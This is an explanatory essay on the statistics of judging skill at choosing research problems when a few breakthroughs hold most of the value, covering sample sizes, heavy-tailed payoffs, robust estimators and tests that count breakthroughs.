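# Telling a better chooser of research problems from a lucky one when a few breakthroughs hold most of the value

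## What a better chooser of research problems is, and what statistical power means

Before any experiment begins, a scientist, funding committee, company or AI system chooses which research problems will get money and years of work. Some of these choosers have much better records than others, but it is hard to check whether they choose better. A few breakthroughs supply most of the value of research, they take years to become apparent, and a chooser who has one may have been lucky.

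If two equally good choosers each pick twenty research problems, and each problem has a 1% chance of becoming a breakthrough, then each chooser has an 18% chance of at least one breakthrough. In 30% of such pairs, one chooser will have at least one breakthrough and the other will have none, so luck can easily explain that difference. If one chooser is instead twice as good, with a 2% chance per problem, and only one of the two has a breakthrough, it will be the better chooser 69% of the time. Picking the chooser with the breakthrough is then more reliable than tossing a coin, but still wrong about three times in ten.

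The question now matters in practice because AI systems make research decisions. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, count picking interesting problems as part of "research taste", but in their benchmark every participant gets a fixed problem and is scored only on the experiments that follow, on tasks with quick feedback. The best model beat their human experts on these tasks. To show that a model also picks better problems than experts do, we would need a different and much slower test.

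### The terms

A *chooser* is any person, committee, funder or AI system that decides which research problems to pursue, and a *choice* is one problem or direction that a chooser selects. The *payoff* of a choice is the value it turns out to have, on a measure such as licence income, lives saved or citations. A *breakthrough* is a choice whose payoff passes a high threshold, fixed before the results are known because anyone who set it afterwards could place it just below their own best result. The *base rate* is the share of choices that become breakthroughs when an ordinary chooser picks them or they are picked at random.

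The *candidate pool* is everything the chooser could have selected at a given date. A good record can come from a good pool. A geneticist who picked problems just after CRISPR made gene editing cheap had a richer pool than one who picked ten years earlier, and would probably have done better than the earlier one even by picking at random. Skill at choosing is how much better a chooser's picks tend to do than random picks from the same pool.

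### Payoffs with a heavy tail

Here are two invented records of ten choices each, with the payoffs in order of size.

| Chooser | Payoffs | Total | Total without the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 30 | 24 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 140 | 147 | 7 |

One item makes up 95% of B's total. Without it, A would be ahead by more than three to one. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when very large values are common enough to dominate the total, and research payoffs tend to look more like B's record than A's. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from firms and universities, and found that the top 10% of each set accounted for between 48% and 93% of the returns.

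That range is wide, and the label "heavy-tailed" covers much of it. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd compare the top 1%'s share of the total across many fields. Among start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator, the top 1% hold more than 80% of the value. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% receive about 7% of the citations. That is not so far from the 3.7% of output that the top 1% produce in thin-tailed jobs such as cooking. Daniel and Todd advise asking how heavy a tail is, not just whether it is heavy.

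The usual measure is the *tail exponent*, written α. For large payoffs x, the chance that a payoff X exceeds x falls off roughly as a power of x:

P(X > x) ≈ C × x^(−α)

where C is a constant. A lower α means a heavier tail. With α = 1, a payoff twice as large is half as common; with α = 3, it is one eighth as common. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, puts the popular "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the items hold four fifths of the total, at an exponent of about 1.14 (solving the equation for an exact power law gives 1.16). Two values of α are turning points. At 2 and below, the distribution has no finite variance, so the spread that an analyst measures keeps growing as the record lengthens. At 1 and below, it has no finite mean either, and the average itself never settles.

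Measured exponents for research fall on both sides of these lines, depending on what counts as the payoff. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, found exponents of about 0.7 for the financial returns to patents and between 3 and 5 for patent citations. With an exponent of 0.7, one in 25 of the inventions that pass some high threshold would also pass a threshold a hundred times higher. With an exponent of 3, one in a million would. At 0.7, the total of a long record is on average only about 3.3 times its largest item.

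Other estimates for monetary payoffs are similar but rougher. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) reports an exponent of about 2/3 for the value of new drugs. Sornette and Zajdenweber's *Economic returns of research* lacked good data on research itself, so it used cinema revenues as a stand-in and found an exponent near 1.5. It is unclear how closely films resemble discoveries in this respect. A power law may also not be the right curve. In a sample of roughly 800 high-value patents described in *Nurturing Breakthroughs*, a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the payoff follows a bell curve) fitted best, and a power law did not fit the sample as a whole. The two curves can look alike over the observed range but imply very different probabilities for larger payoffs. It is therefore safest to treat α as a summary of how quickly payoffs become rarer with size within the observed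 range.

### Four ways of being better

"Better at choosing problems" can mean at least four things, and a test for one of them may miss the others entirely.

One chooser may be better than another because all of its choices are somewhat better. Its typical payoff is then higher, and comparing medians or ranks can detect the difference even if neither record contains a breakthrough. In the table, A's median payoff is 3 and B's is 0.5.

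A chooser may instead find breakthroughs more often. The test for this compares the share of choices in each record that passed the threshold, without using the size of the payoffs. Nearly all the choices in both records will fall short of the threshold, so evidence accumulates slowly.

Evidence accumulates even more slowly if the claim is that a chooser finds *larger* breakthroughs, because only the breakthroughs provide data. At a base rate of 1%, a thousand choices yield about ten breakthroughs to measure.

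A chooser can also be better by having fewer failures. Failures are common, so this is often the easiest advantage to demonstrate. By the standard formula, detecting a drop in the failure rate from 65% to 50% takes about 167 choices per chooser. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure for any two groups with those proportions. But this advantage matters least when a few breakthroughs hold most of the value, and a committee can reduce its failures by picking safe problems and lose its breakthroughs as a result. Scherer and Harhoff argue that nobody should mark down a technology programme for numerous failures, because its few big successes determine its worth.

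Canada's Inventor's Assistance Program, which rates inventions, shows how easily these meanings are confused. Many inventors go ahead whatever the rating. In the data that Daniel and Todd cite, 55% of the inventions with the highest rating reached commercial success, and none of those with the lowest did. So the raters could recognise failures in advance. But a count of successes can't show whether they could also tell a modest success from a huge one.

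The kinds of superiority overlap, because a chooser whose payoffs are all larger also gets more breakthroughs. If payoffs follow a power law with tail exponent α, multiplying every payoff by c raises the share of choices above any high threshold by a factor of c^α. Doubling the rate of breakthroughs therefore takes payoffs 26% larger across the board when α = 3, but 2.7 times as large when the tail is heavier, at α = 0.7.

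### Heavy-tailed results and heavy-tailed ability

Payoffs that differ by a factor of a thousand don't imply that choosers differ by as much. Daniel and Todd explain why by distinguishing performance measured afterwards from performance that someone could have predicted beforehand. Their plainest example is a lottery. The winnings are extremely heavy-tailed, but the players differ in advance only in how many tickets they have bought. If ticket purchases follow a bell curve, so do the predicted winnings.

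The same holds when skill is real and multiplies luck. Write payoff = skill × luck, with the two independent of each other. The expected payoff of a chooser with a known level of skill is then

E[payoff | skill] = skill × E[luck]

and E[luck] is the same number for everybody (provided luck has a finite mean). Expected payoffs are spread out exactly as skill is. If the best chooser has twice the skill of the worst, then the best is worth twice as much, even though luck may leave their actual records a thousandfold apart. Heavy tails can also appear with no heavy-tailed ingredient at all, since the product of many thin-tailed factors tends towards a heavy-tailed result. And a market can stretch a small difference: in the discussion under Daniel and Todd's summary of their work, one reader suggested that the top bestselling authors are only slightly more talented than the rest, in a market where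 the winner takes most, and that citations work in much the same way.

None of this proves that ability is thin-tailed. Daniel and Todd's best guess is that predictable differences in complex work are often heavy-tailed, and they point to science, where past citations predict later ones. But they call this guess debatable and say their review left them a little less confident in it. For a test of choosers, the cautious assumption is that skill differs modestly between them and luck has a very large effect on their results.

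*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) offers a way to measure the mixture of skill and luck. It defines F as the variance in success among people of equal skill, divided by the overall variance in success. F is near 0 in a pure "skill world" and near 1 in a pure "luck world". The best possible prediction from skill explains a share 1 − F of the variance. The measure needs a finite variance, so it doesn't work on raw payoffs with an exponent below 2, but it works on the yes-or-no outcome of whether a choice became a breakthrough.

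### Significance, power and the ordinary sample size

Someone who compares two choosers' records can raise a false alarm, by announcing a difference between equally good choosers, or can miss a difference that exists. The *significance level* is the probability of a false alarm that the tester will accept when the choosers are equal, usually 5%. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size, usually set at 80%. Naqvi and colleagues trace the 80% to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss and offered that ratio as a reasonable default for behavioural research. The *effect size* is the size of the real difference, often measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely single payoffs scatter around their average.

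These quantities fix the number of choices. Suppose that payoffs are thin-tailed, that they scatter with standard deviation σ under both choosers, and that the true averages differ by Δ. With n independent choices each, the observed difference between the two averages has a standard error (its typical chance deviation from the truth) of σ × √(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that line 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So Δ must equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula that Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, set out for clinical trials:

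choices per chooser = 2 × 7.85 × (σ / Δ)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated before rounding the two terms. The formula has a 2 because both records are uncertain. *The experimental design of postmortem studies* tabulates the same constant but gives the formula without the 2. That version would be right for comparing one record with a benchmark whose average is known.

For a difference of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 63 choices per chooser, and the exact method gives 64. A chooser who starts five problems a year needs more than twelve years to make that many. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so a quarter of a standard deviation takes 252 choices each, and a fifth, which Cohen called a small effect, takes 393. Naqvi and colleagues point out that a study planned to detect half a standard deviation has only about 40% power if the true difference is 0.3, so it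 will more likely miss the difference than find it. If such a study finds no significant difference, that is weak evidence that the two choosers are equal.

This is the favourable case, because the formula needs a stable σ and heavy-tailed payoffs may not have one. In the table, B's average is 11.7 higher than A's, but the standard error of that difference is 13.9, because the one payoff that raises B's average also increases the scatter.

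Counting breakthroughs avoids that difficulty, since a yes-or-no outcome always has a finite variance. Suppose 1% of an ordinary chooser's projects become breakthroughs, and 2% of a better chooser's do. These rates are illustrative, not estimates from any field. Over a hundred projects, the ordinary chooser would average one breakthrough and the better chooser two. The ordinary chooser would have a 37% chance of having none, and the better chooser a 13% chance. If breakthroughs hold nearly all the value and are of similar size for both choosers, the better chooser's work is worth about twice as much on average.

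Yet if half the choosers are of each kind, knowing who made a choice explains less than 0.2% of the variance in whether it became a breakthrough. That is close to a world of pure luck by the measure in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. The two choosers differ by about 0.08 of a standard deviation, less than half of what Cohen called a small effect, and detecting the difference takes thousands of choices.

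## How many choices are needed when payoffs are averaged

Comparing two choosers by the average payoff in their records is a weak test, because a single very large payoff can decide the result, and whether a record of ordinary length contains one is largely luck. The average is still what matters to a funder with many projects, whose total return is the average payoff times the number of projects.

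### Raw payoffs and their logarithms

Suppose that payoffs are lognormal and that the better chooser's payoffs are 1.5 times as large across the board. Write s for the standard deviation of the logarithm of the payoff; a larger s means a heavier tail. If the ordinary chooser's payoffs average 1, their variance is e^(s²) − 1. The better chooser's payoffs average 1.5, and their variance is 1.5² = 2.25 times as large. Because the two variances differ, their sum replaces the 2σ² in the formula for thin-tailed payoffs:

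choices per chooser = 7.85 × (1 + 2.25) × (e^(s²) − 1) / 0.5² ≈ 102 × (e^(s²) − 1)

An analyst can also take the logarithm of every payoff and compare the averages of the logarithms. Multiplying a payoff by 1.5 adds ln 1.5, or 0.405, to its logarithm, and the logarithms scatter with standard deviation s under both choosers. So

choices per chooser = 2 × 7.85 × (s / 0.405)² ≈ 95.5 × s²

| s | Share of all value in the top 10% of choices | Choices per chooser, raw averages | Choices per chooser, logarithms |
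|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 175 | 95 |
| 1.5 | 59% | 870 | 215 |
| 2 | 76% | 5,500 | 380 |

Real research may have a higher s than the last row. In Scherer and Harhoff's data, the top 10% share of value ranges from 48% to 93%. Lognormal distributions with those shares have an s of about 1.23 and 2.76. At 2.76, comparing raw payoffs takes more than 200,000 choices per chooser, while comparing their logarithms takes about 730.

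The larger raw figures are also less reliable. The formula assumes that the average of a whole record follows a bell curve, which has a skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of zero. A formula in Taleb's appendix gives a skewness of about 0.5 for the average of 175 payoffs with s = 1, which is tolerable. The skewness rises to 1.1 for 870 payoffs with s = 1.5, and to 5.6 for 5,500 payoffs with s = 2, compared with 2 for an exponential distribution. So the 870 is a rough estimate, and the 5,500 is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

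*Analyzing lognormal data*, a practical guide, recommends comparing logarithms. It warns that treating such data as normal can reduce power by half or more once e^s exceeds 2, which happens when s exceeds 0.69, as it does in every row of the table. It also says that comparing raw values can raise the rate of false alarms, whereas *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* finds that such comparisons usually keep the rate at or below 5% and lose only power. These findings can both be right, because when the choosers are equal, the skews of their two averages cancel in the difference if their records are equally long, but not if one record is much longer.

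Logarithms help this much only because the better chooser's edge raises the payoff of every choice. Suppose instead that its ordinary choices are no better than its rival's, but 2% of its choices are breakthroughs worth 100 times an ordinary choice, against 1% for the rival. Its average payoff is still about 1.5 times as high (2.98 against 1.99), but its average logarithm is only 0.046 higher, because the extra breakthroughs add ln 100 = 4.6 to one choice in a hundred. If ordinary payoffs have s = 1, detecting this edge takes about 9,700 choices per chooser with logarithms and about 6,500 with raw averages. Counting the breakthroughs takes fewer choices than either method.

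Comparing the logarithms of payoffs can even rank the wrong chooser higher. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If a cautious chooser has s = 1 and a bold one has s = 2 and a median payoff 20% lower, the bold chooser's average payoff is 3.6 times as high. With enough data, comparing logarithms would still rank the cautious chooser higher.

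Many research projects also have a payoff of zero, which has no logarithm. A common remedy is to add 1 to every payoff before taking logarithms. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, show that the result then depends on the units of measurement, and that if the two groups differ in how often they score zero, a change of units can produce an effect of any size. In the invented records from the previous section's table, chooser A has a higher average logarithm than chooser B when 1 is added to each payoff, but B's is higher if the analyst first restates the payoffs in hundreds.

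### Payoffs with infinite variance

A lognormal distribution always has a finite variance, so the formula at least gives a number. When the tail exponent is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the formula can't be used. The average payoff in a record still converges to the true mean as the record grows, but more slowly, and a short derivation gives the rate.

The largest of n payoffs is typically about as large as the level that one payoff in n exceeds. Setting C × x^(−α) equal to 1/n and solving for x gives (Cn)^(1/α), so the largest payoff grows as n^(1/α). When α is below 2, the chance error in the total of all n payoffs grows at the same rate, because the few largest payoffs cause most of it. Dividing by n gives the error of the average:

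n^(1/α) / n = n^(−(α−1)/α)

To halve this error, the number of choices has to rise by a factor of 2^(α/(α−1)).

When payoffs have thin tails, halving the error takes 4 times as many choices. It takes 8 times as many at α = 1.5, 64 times at 1.2, and about 280 times at 1.14, Taleb's exponent for the 80/20 pattern. Detecting an edge half as large requires the same increase, so at α = 1.5 it also takes 8 times as many choices. Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, reach the same exponent for algorithms that learn by trial and error which of several options pays best on average.

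With the tail exponents of 3 to 5 that Silverberg and Verspagen report for patent citations, halving the error in an average takes the usual 4 times as many choices. With Sornette and Zajdenweber's exponent of 1.5, it would take 8 times as many. Silverberg and Verspagen's exponent for the financial returns to patents is 0.7, and if that holds all the way up the tail, comparing averages is uninformative however many choices are made.

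### Taleb's kappa

A scaling law gives the cost of the next halving, but not how many choices a test takes in the first place. Taleb offers a measure, κ (kappa), that is meant to answer this for samples of realistic size. Let M(n) be the expected absolute distance between the total of n payoffs and the total's expected value. Then κ is the number that satisfies

M(n) / M(1) = n^(1/(2−κ))

For a bell curve, the error of the total grows as √n, so κ = 0. At κ = 1, the error grows as fast as n, so averaging doesn't help. Taleb treats any κ above 0.15 as a sign that the normal approximation is unreliable.

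For a Pareto distribution (an exact power law above some minimum) with α = 1.5, Taleb's table gives a κ of 0.63 over 100 observations, so the average of 100 payoffs is typically off by about 22% of the true mean. Cutting that error to 11% takes at least 800 choices, and cutting it to 5.5% takes at least 6,400. These figures are for one chooser's average, and a comparison of two choosers has to allow for the errors in both averages.

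Taleb also uses κ to ask how many observations give an average as stable as that of 30 observations from a bell curve with the same M(1). The conversion he prints is wrong. By his own definition, the error of an average of n payoffs is

M(n) / n = M(1) × n^(−(1−κ)/(2−κ))

and for m observations from the bell curve it is M(1) × m^(−1/2). The two are equal when

n = m^((2−κ)/(2(1−κ)))

Taleb instead gives m^(1/(1−κ)), which is larger whenever κ is between 0 and 1. The difference is large in all three of his examples.

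| Distribution | Taleb's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Student t, α = 3 (symmetric) | 120 | 44 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 543 | about 60, and at most 114 |
| Pareto "80/20", α = 1.14 | more than 10⁹ | about 1.6 million |

The 44 comes from Taleb's own exact expression for M(n). For the Pareto distribution with α = 3, the expected absolute error has a ceiling that doesn't depend on κ, because by Jensen's inequality it can't exceed the root-mean-square error. With a minimum payoff of 1, the standard deviation is 0.866 and M(1) is 0.444. The average of n payoffs therefore has an expected absolute error of at most 0.866/√n, while the average of 30 observations from the matching bell curve has one of 0.444/√30 = 0.081. The ceiling falls to 0.081 at n = 114, so 543 can't be right. Interpolating between the values of κ in Taleb's table puts the required n near 60.

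For the 80/20 case, the known limiting distribution of Pareto totals gives 1.6 million observations. That figure is very sensitive to the exponent and falls to about 350,000 if the exponent is 1.16 instead of 1.14. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) repeats the printed formula and all three figures. His broader point still holds after the correction. A Pareto distribution with α = 3 takes twice as many observations as a bell curve even though its variance is finite, and the 80/20 pattern takes more than 50,000 times as many as a bell curve.

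### Why the tail needs an assumed limit

All these calculations treat the shape of the tail as known. If an analyst assumes no limit on the tail, no number of choices is enough, as Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 for tests of an average. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, state that a test that keeps false alarms to a given rate, say 5%, for every distribution with a finite mean can detect a real difference no more often than that, whatever the true distribution is.

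The proof uses a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Suppose that A's payoffs average 1.5 and B's average 1, and that each has made 1,000 choices. Let B* be a chooser just like B, except that each choice also has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 500,000. That raises the average by 0.5, so B* is as good as A. But B* has a 99.9% chance of never getting the huge payoff in 1,000 choices, and its record then looks exactly like one of B's. A valid test may declare A better than B* at most 5% of the time, so it can't declare A better than B more than about 5.005% of the time, even though A is better. Longer records don't help, because for any length, the huge payoff can be made larger and rare enough that it almost certainly won't appear.

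Collecting data until the answer is clear does not help either. Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn (2019), in *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for General Distributions*, studied procedures that sample from several options, can stop at any point, and pick the wrong option with a probability of at most δ. Their Theorem 3 shows that, with no limit on the tails, the expected number of samples from every inferior option is infinite. By an earlier inequality, the expected number of samples times the average evidence each one supplies for telling the true distribution from a rival (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) must be at least ln(1/(2.4δ)), which is 2.12 for δ = 5%. Each of B's choices supplies only about a millionth of a unit of evidence against B*, so ruling B* out takes at least about 2.1 million choices on average. Agrawal and colleagues then prove that any distribution with no upper limit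 has rivals with arbitrarily high means that each sample supplies arbitrarily little evidence against, so no finite number of samples is enough. This holds even for thin-tailed distributions, unless a limit on the tails is set in advance.

A limit restores the test because very rare payoffs can then add only a little to the mean. Suppose we know that the average of the squared payoff is at most 100. A hidden payoff x with chance p adds p × x to the mean and p × x² to the average square. To add 0.5 to the mean without breaking the limit, x can be at most 200, so p must be at least 1 in 400. About 1,200 choices then have a 95% chance of revealing at least one such payoff. If the limit applies instead to the average of x^a, for some a between 1 and 2, the number of choices needed to expose a hidden gap scales as the gap to the power −a/(a−1), the same scaling law as for infinite variance. With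 a known limit of this kind, Agrawal and colleagues construct a procedure whose expected number of samples comes close to the lowest possible as δ shrinks.

A ceiling on payoffs also works, but a high one still leaves many choices needed. If no payoff can exceed 1,000 times B's average, it takes about 6,000 choices to reveal a hidden contribution of 0.5 times that average. If the ceiling is a million times B's average, it takes about 6 million.

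The limit has to come from outside the records. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) makes this point about limits on moments (averages of powers of the payoff). Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) prove something similar in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, even when the variance is known to be finite. They show that nobody can learn the "effective sample size", roughly the part of a sample that is informative about the variance, from the data alone. Two analysts who assume different limits can therefore draw different conclusions from the same two records, and more careful statistics won't settle their disagreement.

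Hammouda and colleagues argue that milder versions of the one-in-a-million payoff of 500,000 arise naturally. In their construction for a sample of 200, the decisive values make up about 1.5% of the population, so a sample contains three of them on average. A sample that contains none can look well behaved because its variance is small, even though its mean is wrong. Their examples are insurance and financial returns, but the description fits research with a 1% base rate of breakthroughs just as well.

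Do and Nguyen weaken the assumption as far as they can for learning by trial and error. Their algorithm has to tell a poor option from a good one whose large rewards have not yet appeared. They allow payoffs of any size, but require the value hidden in a rare event to be at most a fixed multiple of the standard error in a sample just too short to be likely to contain that event. The scatter in the observed payoffs then indicates roughly how much value could still be hidden. Pareto distributions meet this condition if α is not too close to 1. But the user still has to supply the multiple, and the condition may well fail in a field where years of similar, modest results precede one enormous success.

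There is one useful exception, which is when payoffs can't be negative, so a hidden payoff can only raise a chooser's average. Zhu and Duchi show that it is then possible to test whether an average exceeds a fixed figure without assuming anything about the upper tail. But non-negative data alone can't provide a useful upper bound on an average, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. Declaring A better than B requires a lower bound for A and an upper bound for B. If B is a benchmark whose average is known exactly, because somebody has recorded the payoff of every problem in the candidate pool, the lower bound for A is enough.

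### Averages that resist extreme payoffs

Statisticians have also designed estimators of the mean that a single extreme value can't shift much, which Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) survey in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*. *Median-of-means* splits a record into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of these averages. A *trimmed mean* drops the most extreme values and averages the rest. B's invented record, with its single payoff of 140, has a plain average of 14.7. If an analyst splits it into five pairs, the median of the pair averages can't exceed 1.5, however the payoffs are paired, because the 140 affects only one pair's average. Dropping the largest payoff leaves an average of 0.8.

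These estimators mainly make very large errors much rarer. With a finite variance, Lugosi and Mendelson's guarantee for median-of-means is that the error stays below σ × √(32 ln(1/δ)/n), except with probability δ. For the plain average, the bound is σ × √(1/(nδ)). At δ = 5%, the bounds are 9.8 × σ/√n for median-of-means and 4.5 × σ/√n for the plain average, so the plain average has the better guarantee. Median-of-means has the better guarantee only when δ is below about 0.6%. Both methods usually do better than their guarantees, but switching to median-of-means is not guaranteed to improve a test at the 5% level. When the variance is infinite, the advantage described in *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) also lies in how the error depends on δ.

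Robust estimators are subject to the same scaling law. If only moments up to some order a between 1 and 2 are finite, the error of median-of-means shrinks as n^(−(a−1)/a), and Lugosi and Mendelson give a proof that no estimator can improve on this rate for all such distributions. A suitable trimmed mean also attains this rate, according to *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026), which adds that the constants in these guarantees are large. Cutting off large values at a fixed level also requires a known limit on the tail, as *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) points out, so the choice of level still depends on an assumption about the tail.

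Trimming is also a problem when the largest payoffs matter most. *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (2024) describes the general trade-off: if the variance is infinite, removing more of the extremes makes an estimate settle faster but increases its bias. For research payoffs, that bias can be most of the value being estimated. The top 1% of choices hold 22% of all value under a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, and 57% with α = 1.14. If one chooser's payoffs are larger across the board, the trimmed records still show it. But if one chooser is better only because 2% of its choices are breakthroughs, compared with 1% of the other's, removing the top 2% of each record removes nearly all of the difference.

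An analyst can instead keep the largest payoffs and model them separately. The test in Müller's *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) treats the eight largest and eight smallest observations as draws from approximate power-law tails and applies the normal approximation only to the rest. It suits samples of at least 50, and in Müller's simulations its false alarm rate was much closer to the intended rate than those of existing methods. But it assumes a finite variance, which rules out tail exponents of 2 or less, and it isn't much better at detecting real effects.

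## How many choices are needed when only breakthroughs count

If an analyst counts only breakthroughs, an enormous success counts the same as one that barely qualifies. No single payoff can then decide the comparison, but almost all the evidence comes from the few breakthroughs.

In some fields, breakthroughs are what matter. The AI researcher Jason Wei writes in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that the measure of a researcher is "the best five works in your career, not the average". He thinks a researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years. If that means 20 to 30 projects a year and one seminal work every three years, between 1% and 2% of projects are breakthroughs, though this rests on one researcher's impression. If Wei is right, a chooser gains little from making ordinary projects somewhat better, and comparing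 the logarithms of payoffs, which takes far fewer choices, would measure the wrong thing.

### Comparing two counts

Suppose two people make the same number of choices. If they are equally good choosers, each breakthrough is equally likely to belong to either of them, like the toss of a fair coin. If the better chooser finds breakthroughs R times as often, each one belongs to that chooser with probability p = R/(1 + R). We can therefore compare them by testing whether the coin is fair, counting each breakthrough in the two records as one toss and leaving out the failures.

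*A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) traces this conditional test to a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski, whose example was a buyer of clover seed. A sample taken before shipping contained no weed seeds, and an equal sample taken on arrival contained three. If the two rates were the same, all three seeds would land in the same sample a quarter of the time. So three breakthroughs to none does not show that one chooser is better than another. If the choosers were equally good, a split of five to none would still occur 6.25% of the time. Against a rival with none, a chooser needs six breakthroughs to pass a two-sided 5% test.

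For 80% power, the total number of breakthroughs has to be about

T = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

If the better chooser's breakthrough rate is double the other's, p is 2/3 and T is 68. At a base rate of 1%, one choice from each chooser yields 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 breakthroughs on average, so the two need about 2,300 choices each to produce 68 breakthroughs between them.

| Better chooser's rate | Breakthroughs needed, both records together | Choices per chooser, base rate 1% | Choices per chooser, base rate 0.1% |
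|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the base rate | 194 | 7,800 | 78,000 |
| 2 times | 68 | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| 3 times | 29 | 720 | 7,200 |

A chooser who starts five problems a year would need 460 years to make 2,300 choices. Even so, counting breakthroughs requires fewer choices than the other methods so far to detect this kind of advantage. In the earlier example of a chooser with twice as many breakthroughs and no other advantage, comparing raw averages took about 6,500 choices and comparing logarithms about 9,700.

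The table uses a normal approximation. Because breakthroughs come in whole numbers, an exact test needs slightly more of them (about 72 for a doubled rate and 30 for a tripled one), which raises the number of choices by up to about a tenth. *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* (Peña, 2012) compares the two methods for experiments that count tumours in mice. The exact method guaranteed the intended power but required more mice than necessary. The approximation required fewer, but its power was sometimes slightly too low. With low counts, its false alarm rate could also be well above or below the intended one. The approximation is therefore good enough for planning a comparison, but not for judging a record with a handful of breakthroughs.

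Krishnamoorthy and Thomson propose a more sensitive test that does not treat the total as fixed. For the clover seed, it gives a p-value of 0.088 instead of 0.25. The gain shrinks as the counts grow. In one of their larger cases, the required sample falls only from 95 units to 89, so a better test can't reduce the number of choices needed from thousands to dozens.

Both base rates in the table require the same number of breakthroughs, but the lower rate requires more choices to produce them. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves a more general result for logistic regression, a standard model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from other information. When the outcome is rare, the error of the estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of events, not of the number of observations. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare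 Events Data* (2021) extends this to more flexible models. Wang also shows that an analyst can discard most of the non-events without losing precision if those kept still far outnumber the events. Someone studying what breakthroughs have in common therefore needs details of every breakthrough but of only a sample of the failures.

### When the base rate is already known

If somebody has followed up the whole candidate pool, the base rate p₀ is known and only one chooser's rate, p₁, is in doubt. The number of choices is then

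n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 1% and p₁ = 2%, this gives about 1,000 choices from one chooser, compared with 2,300 from each of two. At a base rate of 0.1% it gives about 10,000.

A long record of ordinary choices works nearly as well as a known base rate. If that record is ten times as long as the tested chooser's, the tested chooser needs about 1,100 choices. But the benchmark has to come from the same pool of problems as the tested choices. If the tester assumes a base rate of 1% but random picks from the chooser's pool had a 1.5% chance of a breakthrough, an ordinary chooser with 1,000 choices would pass the test about a quarter of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

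### One career

A researcher who takes on three new problems a year for thirty years makes 90 choices. If each has a 1% chance of leading to a breakthrough, that yields 0.9 breakthroughs on average, and at 2% it yields 1.8. To make the test as easy as possible, we can treat the 1% base rate as known and use a one-sided 5% test, checking only whether the researcher does better than that rate.

A chooser needs at least four breakthroughs to pass. Three are too few because an ordinary chooser has a 6% chance of getting at least that many. The chance of an ordinary chooser getting at least four is only 1.3%. But a chooser who is twice as good has only an 11% chance of getting at least four, so the test misses about nine out of ten such choosers. For an 80% chance of passing, a chooser would need a breakthrough rate about six times the base rate.

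Comparing two such careers with each other is harder still. To pass a one-sided test, the better chooser needs five breakthroughs if the rival has none, or seven if the rival has one. The chance of a result that lopsided is under 2%. The better chooser still finishes ahead 59% of the time, level 23% and behind 18%, so when one of the two is ahead, picking the leader is right about three times in four. To reach 2,300 choices per side, we would have to pool about 25 careers of each kind and know in advance which careers belong together.

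Skill would be easier to detect in AI research as Wei describes it. At 25 projects a year, a thirty-year career contains 750 choices, and the same one-sided test against a known base rate of 1% would detect a doubled rate nearly three quarters of the time. This assumes the 25 projects are separate choices, not variations on one or two ideas.

Judging people by their best five works also requires knowing how many projects they tried. Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito (2023), in *Rank analysis of most cited publications*, built an index from the world ranks of a country's ten most cited papers and tested it on simulated records. A record of 200 papers scored 0.394, and a record of 800 papers, whose typical paper had little more than half as many citations, scored 0.389. They designed the index to reflect size as well as efficiency, which makes sense for measuring a country's total contribution. As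 a measure of skill at choosing problems, it would give a prolific but mediocre chooser almost the same score as a selective one.

### Records with no breakthrough

An ordinary chooser has a 40% chance of finishing a 90-choice career with no breakthrough, and one who is twice as good has a 16% chance. A record with no breakthroughs therefore favours the ordinary chooser by only about 2.5 to 1.

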